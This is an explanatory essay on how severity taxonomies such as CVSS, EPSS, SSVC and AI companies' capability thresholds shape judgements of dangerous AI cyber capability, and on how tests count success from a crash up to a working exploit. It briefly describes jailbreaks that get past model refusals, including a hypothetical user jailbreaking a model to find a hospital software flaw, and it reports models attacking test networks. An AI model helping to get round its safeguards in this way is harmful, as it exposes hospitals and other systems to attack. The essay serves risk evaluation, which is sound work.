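# How severity taxonomies shape what counts as a dangerous AI capability

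## What severity ratings do in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

A severity taxonomy sorts flaws, agents, outcomes or incidents into ordered levels of seriousness. Software security teams use these taxonomies to decide which bugs to fix first, and public health agencies use them to decide which pathogens need the tightest control. AI companies adopted the practice in 2023, when some began publishing policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Whether one of these companies calls a model dangerous depends on both what the model can do and how the company has sorted and ranked the harms it is looking for.

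### Severity, likelihood and capability

Severity is how bad a flaw, event or outcome would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. Risk combines the two, most simply by multiplying them. An accident that would kill 1,000 people and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening this year has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths. An accident that would kill one person and has an even chance of happening has an expected toll of 0.5. Measured only by expected deaths, the second accident is the larger risk, although the first is far more severe.

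Regulators in older safety-critical industries specify a severity and set a numerical limit on its likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

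AI developers mostly use capability thresholds in place of severity ratings. A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or other action. (Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and restricted access.) Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain such thresholds. Developers then measure the model's ability, and severity is their reason for caring about it. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that definition but gives OpenAI only 10% for quantified risk tolerance, because the company attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

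Ziosi and colleagues make a related argument that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect context, such as who the attackers are, which makes it hard to say how strong a safeguard should be. That seems right, but it is unclear what developers could use instead. Airlines have decades of crash records, whereas historical data on rare and severe AI harms are sparse or absent, as Ziosi and colleagues note. OpenAI considers likelihood at a later stage. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, staff use their judgement to assess how likely severe harm would be in deployment once the safeguards are in place.

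A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable or carry out serious harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", however impressive the skill is. In the explainer's analogy, the harmful outcome lies behind a gate, and the actor's skills, money and equipment form a ladder to which AI can add rungs. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be. The two are easy to confuse because test designers grade their tasks by difficulty. For example, deleting a hospital's only backup might be easier than a long, intricate attack on a practice network, even though the practice attack harms nobody.

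### From a harm category to a safeguard

A developer starts with a category of harm and imagines a threat scenario in which somebody causes it. The developer then describes the ability the scenario would require (the capability threshold) and builds a test for that ability. Finally, the developer converts the test score into a rating and applies the safeguard that goes with that rating. Every step uses some definition of severity.

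In a hypothetical test, a developer gives a new model the code of a file-transfer program that many hospitals run. The model makes twenty attempts to find flaws in the program, working on an isolated machine. In six attempts, it produces an input that crashes the program. In one of those six, it also writes an exploit, meaning working code that uses the flaw to take over the server.

The harm category is cyberattack, and the developer must decide how severe an attack has to be to count. Suppose an attacker with this exploit could shut down the systems of forty hospitals for a week, at a cost of $200 million. That is about a thousandth of the financial damage in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Unless the outage also killed or gravely injured thousands of patients, a developer using that definition could exclude it at this step, while a developer with a lower threshold would continue the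 assessment.

The next step is to write the threat scenario: who attacks, what they attack, by which steps and with what result. (Security engineers use "threat modelling" to mean working out the threats to a system. Ziosi and colleagues warn that in AI risk management it sometimes means working out the threats the system poses to others.) One team might write about a gang that holds a single hospital to ransom, another about a coordinated attack on forty hospitals. The more severe the outcome a team has in mind, the more steps the model has to complete before the scenario becomes feasible, and the higher the capability threshold tends to be.

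Suppose a threshold is that a model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software without expert help. Applying it requires a separate scale for rating how serious software flaws are. Real thresholds can also depend on such a scale. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity is to develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems with no human intervention. (A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it.) Applying that wording requires a second taxonomy that defines the severity levels.

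The score then depends on what counts as success. If a crash counts, the model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. If only a working exploit counts, it succeeded in 1 of 20, or 5%. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the security company Irregular proposes that testers sort their tasks by difficulty, plot the success rate at each level, and find where the curve crosses a preset cut-off, such as 10%. If the hospital program belongs to difficulty level four, the model reaches that level when crashes count as successes, but not when only working exploits do. Irregular concedes that a single number discards information, but defends using one because decision-makers often need it. The cut-off should also reflect a judgement about severity, because a 5% success rate is reassuring if each failed attempt sets the attacker back a month, but much less so if the attacker can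 simply run the model another hundred times.

The count almost automatically determines the rating and the safeguard. For the same model behavior, a developer using the generous count rates the model as over the threshold and holds back its release until filters and monitoring are ready, while a developer using the strict count releases it.

OpenAI publicly followed this chain in August 2026. Astra, a model then in development, performed strongly enough in evaluations that the company, also drawing on expert assessments, concluded it could not rule out the Critical level. It therefore paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it monitored every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI changed these safeguards without having established that Astra met the threshold, so it had in effect also chosen how to handle a doubtful rating.

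### Four objects of rating

"Severity" can describe a software flaw, a biological agent, the size of an outcome or a failure of safeguards, and much confusion comes from using a word defined for one of these to describe another.

The usual scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose formula gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes these scores, but NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." NVD staff score a flaw's innate characteristics, not whether anyone is attacking it or how much a particular organisation depends on the software. When a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, NVD staff assume the worst and assign 10.0, so the hospital program's flaw could get the highest score only because information was missing. Other organisations then base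 requirements on the scores. For example, merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw with a score of 4.0 or more, according to the *User Guide* from FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS.

A biological severity rating applies to a pathogen or toxin. OpenAI uses one to explain its Critical level for biology, which covers a model that enables an expert to develop something comparable to a novel "CDC Class A" agent, a reference to the US public health agency's top class. An agent's class does not indicate whether a novice could obtain or make it, which is what an AI company mostly wants to know.

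Ratings of an outcome count deaths, injuries or money, whatever the cause. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is of this kind.

The newest use of severity ratings is for failures of safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks after re-deploying its model Claude Fable 5. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). An assessor scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get it.

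Suppose the hospital flaw scores 9.8 on CVSS, which makes it Critical. Suppose also that the model would normally have refused to look for it, that a user got round the refusal with a jailbreak, and that free scanners already find the same flaw. The jailbreak then gives attackers nothing new, so scoring under Anthropic's draft stops at CJS-0. The $200 million outage is also well below OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm. All three ratings are correct, because CVSS rates the code, Anthropic's draft rates the jailbreak, and OpenAI's threshold applies to the week of disruption. If scanners only later become able to find a flaw, the jailbreak's score falls, but a score for the flaw's innate characteristics stays the same.

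A "critical" rating on one scale has no fixed equivalent on another. To convert between them, someone would have to specify who uses the flaw, against what, and with what help, which amounts to writing the threat scenario. Even scales that rate the same thing can use the word differently. Version 2 of CVSS had no Critical band, and NVD labelled scores from 7.0 to 10.0 High. Version 3 labels scores of 9.0 and above Critical.

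AI companies differ just as much. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes High capability as ability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as ability that could introduce unprecedented new ones. Both levels refer to the same severe harm, so Critical requires a new pathway but not a larger death toll. In the excerpts that METR collects, Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled actor to develop and deliver a known weapon, while OpenAI rates meaningful help to "novice" actors with known biological or chemical threats as High. The same model could plausibly be Critical under Microsoft's framework and High under OpenAI's, depending on how each company reads "low-skilled" and "novice".

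### Ordered levels without fixed gaps

Most severity scales are ordinal, meaning that their levels have an order but the gaps between them have no fixed size. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the hardness of minerals as the classic example. A mineral that scratches another gets a higher number, but the numbers don't measure how much harder it is. Any relabelling that keeps the order, such as changing 1, 2, 3 to 1, 10, 500, works equally well.

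A rule such as "no release at High or above" is safe because it uses only the order of the levels, and medians are safe too. Adding or averaging the level numbers can mislead because it treats every step as equal. Suppose testers find two jailbreaks in each of two models. Model A's are at levels 4 and 1, and model B's are both at level 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so B looks worse. But Anthropic intends its bands to be exponential, with each step several times more serious than the last. If "several" means five, and a level 1 finding counts as one unit, then level 3 is worth 25 units and level 4 is worth 125. Model A's total is 126 and model B's is 50, so A is worse. The ranking flips whenever each step multiplies seriousness by more than about 1.6, and the level numbers don't specify the multiplier.

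Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal data than his reputation suggests. He wrote that such averages are in error to the extent that the gaps between levels are unequal, but he thought that outlawing them would probably serve no good purpose because they often lead to fruitful results. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject the whole typology as a guide to method, objecting that it ignores decades of development in data analysis. On either view, anyone who adds severity levels together is assuming that the steps between them are equal, and needs to justify that assumption.

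Anthropic's severity scheme for jailbreaks sums the scores on four axes, so once a jailbreak gives an attacker any gain, an extra point for being easy to discover adds as much to the total as an extra point for what it lets the attacker do. Anthropic calls the scheme an early draft. Assessors can raise the final level where the sum seems to underestimate the real-world risk, but they cannot lower a level that is too high.

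CVSS also turns ordered judgements into a number, and NIST (2022), the US standards institute, has tested its version 3 equation against the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS. Critics had questioned features of the equation that its specification does not justify. The equation differed from the maintainers' opinion by an average of 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, and by 0.40 at most. NIST took this as validation that the equation represents the maintainers' knowledge to roughly that precision. This is a decent justification for the formula as a summary of expert judgement, but weaker support for the scores as a guide to damage, since the maintainers could all be wrong in the same direction. Checking for that would take data on what attackers went on to do with the flaws being scored.

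## How CVSS scores a software flaw, and why scorers disagree

To score a flaw with CVSS, a scorer makes eight judgements about it and enters them into a calculator, which uses a formula to turn them into a number. The same judgements always produce the same number, so when two people's scores differ, they have judged the flaw differently. The result of a test that credits an AI model with finding "critical" flaws therefore depends on how someone judged each flaw.

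### The eight metrics and the formula

In version 3.1 of the standard, FIRST calls these judgements the base metrics. Four of them describe how easy the flaw is to exploit. Attack Vector describes how close an attacker has to get, from anywhere on the internet (Network) to touching the machine (Physical). Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect the attack to work every time, and High if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. Privileges Required describes any access the attacker needs beforehand, such as an administrator's account. User Interaction describes whether somebody else has to act, such as by opening a file.

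Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability cover the damage an attacker can do by reading data, altering it, or stopping the system from working. The scorer rates each as High, Low or None. The remaining metric, Scope, is Changed if the damage crosses a security boundary, for example when a flaw lets an attacker escape the sandbox that confines a program.

Each value has a weight:

| Metric | Weights |
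|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (with Scope Changed, Low is 0.68 and High is 0.5) |
| User Interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

When Scope is Unchanged, the calculation has four steps:

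1. Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
2. Impact = 6.42 × impact sub-score
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
4. Base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. When Scope is Changed, impact becomes 7.52 × (sub-score − 0.029) − 3.25 × (sub-score − 0.02)¹⁵, and the calculator multiplies the sum in step 4 by 1.08 before applying the cap.

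The first step makes each further kind of damage add less than the one before. One High rating gives a sub-score of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91. A flaw that only lets an attacker shut a system down therefore gets about 61% of the impact points of one that allows a complete takeover.

FIRST's expert group set the weights by sorting real vulnerabilities into severity bands and then adjusting the formula, with help from the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, until the scores matched the bands to within half a point. A combination of metric values that the experts considered High can therefore score from 6.6 to 9.3, so its published label can be Medium or Critical instead of High.

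### One flaw, four scores

Suppose the hospital file-transfer program from the earlier example mishandles a malformed message and overwrites part of its own memory. An attacker can send the message over the internet without an account or any action from anyone at the hospital. The damage stays inside the program's own security boundary. These facts determine Attack Vector, Privileges Required, User Interaction and Scope. The other four metrics depend on whether the attack works reliably and whether it can do more than crash the program.

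If the attack is reliable, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. If the attack is complex, 0.44 replaces 0.77 and exploitability falls to 2.22. If the attacker can only crash the program, Availability is High and Confidentiality and Integrity are None, so impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. If the attacker can take over the server, all three are High and impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87.

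| | Reliable attack | Complex attack |
|---|---|---|
| Crash only | 7.5 (High) | 5.9 (Medium) |
| Full takeover | 9.8 (Critical) | 8.1 (High) |

Two judgements move the same bug from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.8 (Critical). A hospital that patches everything scoring 7.0 or more would ignore the bug at the first score and rush to fix it at the second.

The specification partly supports both readings. Scorers are meant to assume the "reasonable worst case", which supports scoring the flaw as a takeover, since overwritten memory sometimes lets an attacker run code. They are also meant to limit the impact to an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, which supports scoring it as a crash until someone writes an exploit. A specialist might need weeks to find out which reading is right.

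Scorers can disagree even about the crash. If the program restarts by itself a second later, a scorer might decide that the attacker cannot fully deny service and rate Availability as Low. The score is then 5.3, or 3.7 if the attack is complex, and 3.7 is in the Low band.

FIRST provides two optional sets of metrics that can adjust these scores. Temporal metrics cover things that change over time, such as whether working exploit code exists. One of them, Report Confidence, has a value for flaws whose cause is unknown, such as FIRST's example of an intermittent crash with signs of memory corruption. Applying that value and recording that no exploit exists lowers the takeover score from 9.8 to 8.3. Environmental metrics cover how much a particular organisation depends on the system. The crash-only score rises from 7.5 to 9.3 for a hospital where losing the program would be catastrophic, and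 falls to 5.7 for an office that would barely notice.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released version 4.0 of CVSS in November 2023. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists a new metric, Attack Requirements, which separates conditions in the target's set-up from the work of defeating its defences. The User Interaction metric now distinguishes passive from active involvement. FIRST also retired the Scope metric, so scorers rate damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems separately.

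The new names for CVSS scores are meant to show which metrics were used. CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, CVSS-BT adds threat metrics, CVSS-BE adds environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE uses all three. If nobody fills in the threat and environmental metrics, the calculator defaults to the most severe values (FIRST, 2023, user guide). A CVSS-B score is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

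Version 4.0 also drops the simple formula. FIRST's experts ranked groups of metric combinations by severity, and the calculator finds the flaw's group and interpolates within it. With a reliable attack, the hospital program's flaw scores 8.7 for a crash and 9.3 for a takeover. The gap is much smaller than in version 3.1, but it still crosses the line between High and Critical. The scorer also has fewer ways to record doubt about whether the flaw allows a crash or a takeover. The new version removed the Report Confidence metric, according to *CVSS V4.0*, an explainer from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

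### How often scorers disagree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score flaws from short written descriptions under version 3.1. Each person scored four items from a set of six vulnerabilities and two lesser weaknesses, such as a server that reveals its version number. The researchers focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, which experts had told them scorers often argue about.

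For a Google Chrome flaw that a malicious PDF could trigger, about 70% of participants chose Network as the Attack Vector and 30% chose Local. The PDF arrives over a network, but Chrome opens it on the victim's machine, so both answers make some sense. Participants disagreed more about Scope, and one said that asking ten people would get you "10 coin tosses". For each of the five flaws on which the researchers tested Scope, roughly 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed.

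Some of these disagreements barely matter. For example, an Adobe Acrobat flaw in the survey scores 7.8 with a Local attack vector and 8.8 with a Network one, but both scores are rated High. People who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate. Those who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them. One participant admitted to picking a Physical attack vector just to bring the score down to Low.

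Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same items again, along with two new ones. The study's headline result is that 68% changed their severity ratings, which must mean that they changed at least one of the two repeated ratings. For individual items, the share who changed ranged from 34% to 56%. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) ended up in a different band. 27 went up and 24 went down, so the changes look more like noise than like people becoming stricter. Ratings changed almost as often for the two ordinary flaws (42% of repeat ratings) as for the lesser weaknesses, which some participants didn't think counted as vulnerabilities at all.

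The survey may exaggerate how much scorers disagree, because scorers at work usually know the product better and often have colleagues check their scores. Wunder and colleagues also did not test Attack Complexity or the impact metrics, which matter most in the hospital example, because these depend too much on context to fit into a short description. In the free-text comments, participants complained about missing context 67 times for the impact metrics and 8 times for Attack Vector. Scorers could well disagree more about impact than about the metrics the survey tested.

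An earlier survey by Holm and Afridi (2015) covered whole scores. In it, 384 people scored flaws under CVSS version 2, and 38% of the resulting severity ratings differed from NVD's, according to Wunder and colleagues.

### When vendors and NVD score the same flaw

NVD's records show disagreements about complexity and impact. Published flaws get catalogue numbers called CVEs, and the organisation that issues a number can submit CVSS values with it. NVD compares some of those values with the ones its analysts choose.

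NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 02/25/2026* (2026) compares NVD's ratings of ten flaws with those of HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes. The two agreed on 64 of 80 metric values (80%), but they disagreed on at least one value for every flaw. On six flaws, HackerOne rated Attack Complexity as High and NVD rated it as Low, because NVD's analysts found no mention of the special conditions that would justify High. Two of those six are real cases that exactly match the hospital program's crash, and HackerOne's values give them a score of 5.9, while NVD's give 7.5.

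NVD's analysts also had to interpret missing information in other cases. For one flaw, they raised all three impact ratings from Low to High because the description listed no limiting factors. For another, they lowered Confidentiality and Availability from High to None because they found no sign of such impacts. Both choices are defensible, but a scorer with access to the product might not have had to guess.

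The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, provides a larger sample. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 06/15/2026* (2026) covers 40 flaws, each scored on eight metrics. NVD's values match those listed for kernel.org on 274 of 320 metrics, or 86%, but only 17 flaws match on all eight. For nine flaws, the values listed for kernel.org describe a full compromise, while NVD's describe only a loss of availability. For one of these, CVE-2026-22988, the formula gives 7.8 with the kernel.org values and 5.5 with NVD's.

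NVD's analysts can be stricter or more lenient than other scorers. In the HackerOne comparison, most of their changes made a flaw look more severe, but in the June kernel comparison, every change made it look less severe.

NVD will now give fewer flaws a second score. NIST (2026), which runs NVD, announced in April that it would no longer routinely score a flaw if the submitting organisation had already done so. It also stopped trying to analyse every CVE and began prioritising those with the greatest potential for widespread impact. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NVD's staff processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Users can request a separate score by email. Without one, the submitter's score stands, so disagreements will be harder to see even if scorers agree no more often than before.

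### Severity scores used as risk scores

Another criticism, made by Spring and colleagues in 2018, is that organisations treat a base score as a measure of risk. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 56% of participants used CVSS to assess risk and 59% used it to decide what to fix first. Only 55% used the optional temporal or environmental metrics at work, although 70% wanted to adjust base scores with at least one of them.

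Defenders of CVSS reply that FIRST never intended the base score to be used alone. In the specification, it tells organisations to add temporal and environmental scores, and to consider factors outside CVSS, such as financial losses and threats to life. FIRST made this point more prominent in version 3.1, according to INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*.

This reply is fair to the designers, but it doesn't help much in practice. Publishers typically release only the base metrics, so an organisation with thousands of flaws would have to work out the rest for each one. Outside rules also encourage organisations to rely on the base score alone. A developer who signs as msw, in *Re: [RFC PATCH 2/2] doc: distros*, wrote on the kernel mailing list in 2024 that compliance rules often point companies to the scores in NVD as an objective third-party assessment. Security vendors have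 also spent years selling the rule "patch everything CVSS 7 and above", as the consultant Kip Boyle put it in SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction*.

### Why curl and the Linux kernel object

Some software projects have concluded that even a careful base score would mislead their users. One is curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, which has more than twenty billion installations. In *CVSS is dead to us*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2025), argues that no single number can describe a flaw across so many different uses. CVSS also has no input for how many users a flaw affects, and it tends to give network software high scores. The curl team instead uses its knowledge of the code to rate each flaw on a four-level scale from low to critical.

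Other organisations score curl's flaws anyway. The curl team rated CVE-2024-11053 as low because an attack required an unusual set of circumstances. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave it 9.1, and security websites began reporting a critical flaw in curl. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score at least to 5.3, which the calculator could produce, and within ninety minutes CISA changed it to 3.4 without explanation. The team also rated CVE-2023-27536 as low, but NVD gave it 9.8, then lowered the score to 7.5 after Stenberg complained.

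These cases are anecdotes from an annoyed maintainer, and one commenter on the blog post blamed them on careless scoring by CISA rather than on CVSS, which is partly right. But a scorer who doesn't know the software has to guess at the metrics, and a score given to one decimal place makes the guess look precise. The curl team considered submitting its own scores to prevent this, but decided that inventing them would be close to lying.

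The Linux kernel's developers have a more basic objection. Linux runs on phones, servers and industrial equipment, and the developers do not know which parts of it any given user relies on. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Linux CVE assignment process*, writes that anyone who offers a severity score for a kernel flaw without knowing the user's situation "is lying to you". A flaw that requires plugging in a USB device might be serious on a laptop and irrelevant on a locked-away server. The kernel's CVE team has asked NIST to stop scoring its flaws, and it advises users to install every stable update. (It is unclear how this fits with the CVSS values that NVD lists under kernel.org's name.)

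The team issues about 60 CVEs a week, partly because it counts any crash that a user can trigger as a vulnerability. Only about ten apply to a typical system. A bug that corrupts stored files gets no CVE because it falls outside the official definition of a vulnerability, though Kroah-Hartman thinks it should get one. A user who looks only at severity scores would miss such a bug.

People who have to choose between kernel fixes are also unhappy with CVSS. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Alsawaf (2026), an engineer at the Linux vendor CIQ, complained that the scores barely separate flaws that matter from theoretical ones. The example was Copy Fail, which scored 7.8 and did turn out to matter. NVD's values in the June comparison give 19 of the 40 kernel flaws the same score. Any reliable attack that takes a local user from a basic account to full control gets 7.8, whether it works on nearly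 every machine or only on a rare configuration.

### EPSS, KEV and SSVC

Three other systems supply information that a base score leaves out. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model, trained on past attacks, to identify which features of a flaw tend to precede exploitation, and FIRST updates the estimates daily. One flaw might score 9.8 on CVSS and have an EPSS probability of 0.1%, while another scores 7.5 and has a probability of 40%. Many organisations would sensibly fix the lower-scoring flaw first. However, EPSS does not estimate damage, and because its model is trained only on detected attacks, it may miss quiet attacks on a few chosen targets.

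CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA created it in 2021 and ordered US civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. Being listed is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous. But a flaw is added only after someone has used it in an attack and someone else has noticed, so its absence from the list is weak evidence that it is safe.

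Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much essential services and public well-being depend on the system. The answers lead to one of four recommendations: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. If criminals were running automated attacks that took full control of the hospitals' servers, the recommendation would be Act. It would be Track if nobody had an exploit, the attack was hard to automate and could only crash the program, and little depended on the system. Two hospitals can reach different answers about the same flaw without either being wrong. Analysts still have to decide whether an attacker could take over the program or only crash it, because that determines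 whether control is total or partial.

EPSS and KEV don't cover a flaw that an AI model has just discovered in a test, because EPSS scores only published CVEs and KEV lists only flaws that attackers have exploited. An evaluator can still apply SSVC to a hypothetical victim or calculate a CVSS score, but both require judging what an attacker could do with the flaw. If the model has produced only a crash, the evaluator has to make that judgement without an exploit to confirm it.

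## What cyber tests count as success, from a crash to a working exploit

Crashes are the easiest result to count when testing whether an AI model can hack, because a computer can detect them automatically. But it usually takes several more steps to turn a crash into a successful attack, and tests that all report a "success rate" often count success at different steps.

### The steps from a crash to a compromise

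A crash shows only that some input made a program fail. Finding one takes persistence more than insight. Fuzzers, tools that feed a program vast numbers of random inputs, have found crashes for decades.

A crash points to a security flaw if someone could use it to break a rule that the system should enforce. A program that crashes when its owner types nonsense into a settings file has an ordinary bug, but one that crashes when a stranger sends it a message may have a vulnerability. Telling the difference requires understanding the code well enough to trace the crash to its cause and work out who controls the input.

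A flaw is controllable if an attacker can choose what goes wrong, such as which part of memory the program overwrites and with what. Many flaws never become controllable, because the damage affects nothing useful to the attacker or varies with each attempt. Controlling a flaw takes detailed knowledge of how the program and the machine arrange their data.

Code execution means the program runs instructions the attacker chose. Operating systems and browsers have protections against this, so an attacker usually has to combine several partial forms of control, sometimes from several flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exploit also has to be reliable, since an attacker may get only one try.

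To compromise a defended system, an attacker has to get into a network, move to the machines that matter, and evade or outpace the defenders. This depends more on planning and recovering from failed attempts than on knowing any one program. It doesn't always require the earlier steps, because an attacker with a stolen password might not need a software flaw.

The term "proof of concept" blurs these steps. Many researchers use it for an input that demonstrates a flaw. Cheng and colleagues distinguish this from an exploit because it doesn't show that an attacker could cause harm. Others use the term for anything that looks like attack code. The security company VulnCheck reviews public proofs of concept, and its most common reason for rejecting one from the code-sharing site GitHub is that it contains no exploit code (Peterson, 2026, *Death By 20,000 PoCs*).

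### When a crash is all the attacker needs

The steps rank how much control an attacker has, but the harm at each step also depends on what the software does. Suppose a photo viewer and a power-grid controller share a piece of code that crashes on a malformed file. The photo viewer's user can reopen it, but if the controller crashes, the grid's operators might lose the ability to switch a substation's circuits, and an attacker could crash it again whenever it restarts. An attacker who wants a blackout might not need to take over the controller, so the malformed file could already be a working exploit, even though a test that counts only code execution as success would record it as a crash.

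Not every controller crash is a disaster. The controller might have a backup, or the crash might leave the circuits safely as they were. The controller may also be on a network that outsiders can't reach, in which case the attacker has to break into the network first, which is the hardest part.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, simulates an attack on an industrial control network in a test called Cooling Tower. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 1.4 of the test's seven steps, the best result among the five models listed at the larger computing budget in Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). These results are better evidence about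 the danger to a power grid than a count of crashes in controller software, because the model also has to reach the controller.

Two real flaws that Mythos Preview found also rank differently by control and by severity. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, only lets a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most critical flaw the model found in OpenBSD in a thousand runs, because repeated crashes could bring down company networks or core internet services. The other, in the widely used video library FFmpeg, lets an attacker write a few bytes where they don't belong. That is a step towards control, but Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical, because they think it would be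 hard to turn into an exploit. A tester who ranked the two only by how much control they give an attacker might wrongly put the FFmpeg flaw first.

### One test run with four headlines

In a hypothetical test, a model attacks 200 programs once each and crashes 100 of them. Reviewers find that 30 of the crashes expose security flaws. The model turns six of those flaws into exploits that run code, and one of the exploits gets it into a hardened test network.

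| What counts as success | Successes | Rate per attempt | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 100 | 50% | "AI breaks half of all programs tested" |
| A security flaw | 30 | 15% | "AI finds 30 vulnerabilities" |
| A working exploit | 6 | 3% | "AI writes six working exploits" |
| Compromise of a hardened target | 1 | 0.5% | "AI breaks into a hardened network" |

All four headlines describe the same run, but the model would exceed a developer's 10% cut-off under only the first two definitions.

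The definition of success also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Suppose the previous model caused 90 crashes and wrote one working exploit, and the new model causes 100 crashes and writes six. The new model is 11% better by crashes but six times better by exploits. A developer who tracked only crashes could miss the increase in exploits, which is the more important change.

The drawback of counting only the hardest step is that successes are rare. With 100 crashes in 200 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the model's true crash rate runs from about 43% to 57%. With one compromise in 200 attempts, the interval for the compromise rate runs from almost zero to nearly 3%. A developer would need many more attempts, or a test that starts further along in the attack, to tell whether the model had improved.

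A test that starts with a known security flaw has a different denominator from one that starts with only a program. The model wrote exploits in 3% of its attempts, but for 20% of the flaws it found. A test that gives the model a known flaw and asks for an exploit measures something like the 20%. This is reasonable to measure, since attackers can also read about known flaws, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to succeed when it has to find the flaw itself.

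### CyberGym and the limits of counting crashes

CyberGym, which several developers use when they release models, tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects, taken from the records of a Google fuzzing service. In the main version of the test, the model gets a short description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one.

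Crashes in this test are more informative than ordinary crashes because the researchers add a sanitizer to each program, a set of checks that halts the program as soon as it does something unsafe, such as reading memory it shouldn't. A success therefore shows a real error of a kind that attackers often use, sometimes one that wouldn't crash a normal copy of the program. It doesn't show whether an attacker could control the error.

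Running the input on the fixed program confirms that the model found the intended flaw. But some inputs crashed the fixed version too, and by analysing them, Wang and colleagues discovered ten previously unknown flaws. Those attempts counted as failures under the scoring rule, even though an unknown flaw would usually be worth far more to an attacker than an old one with a fix available.

CyberGym also has harder and easier versions. In the hardest, the model gets the code without a description and has to look for flaws. In the easiest, it also gets the details of a crash and the developers' fix, much like an attacker who studies a new security update to work out what it repaired. The same model could get very different scores on the two, so readers need to know the version to interpret a CyberGym score.

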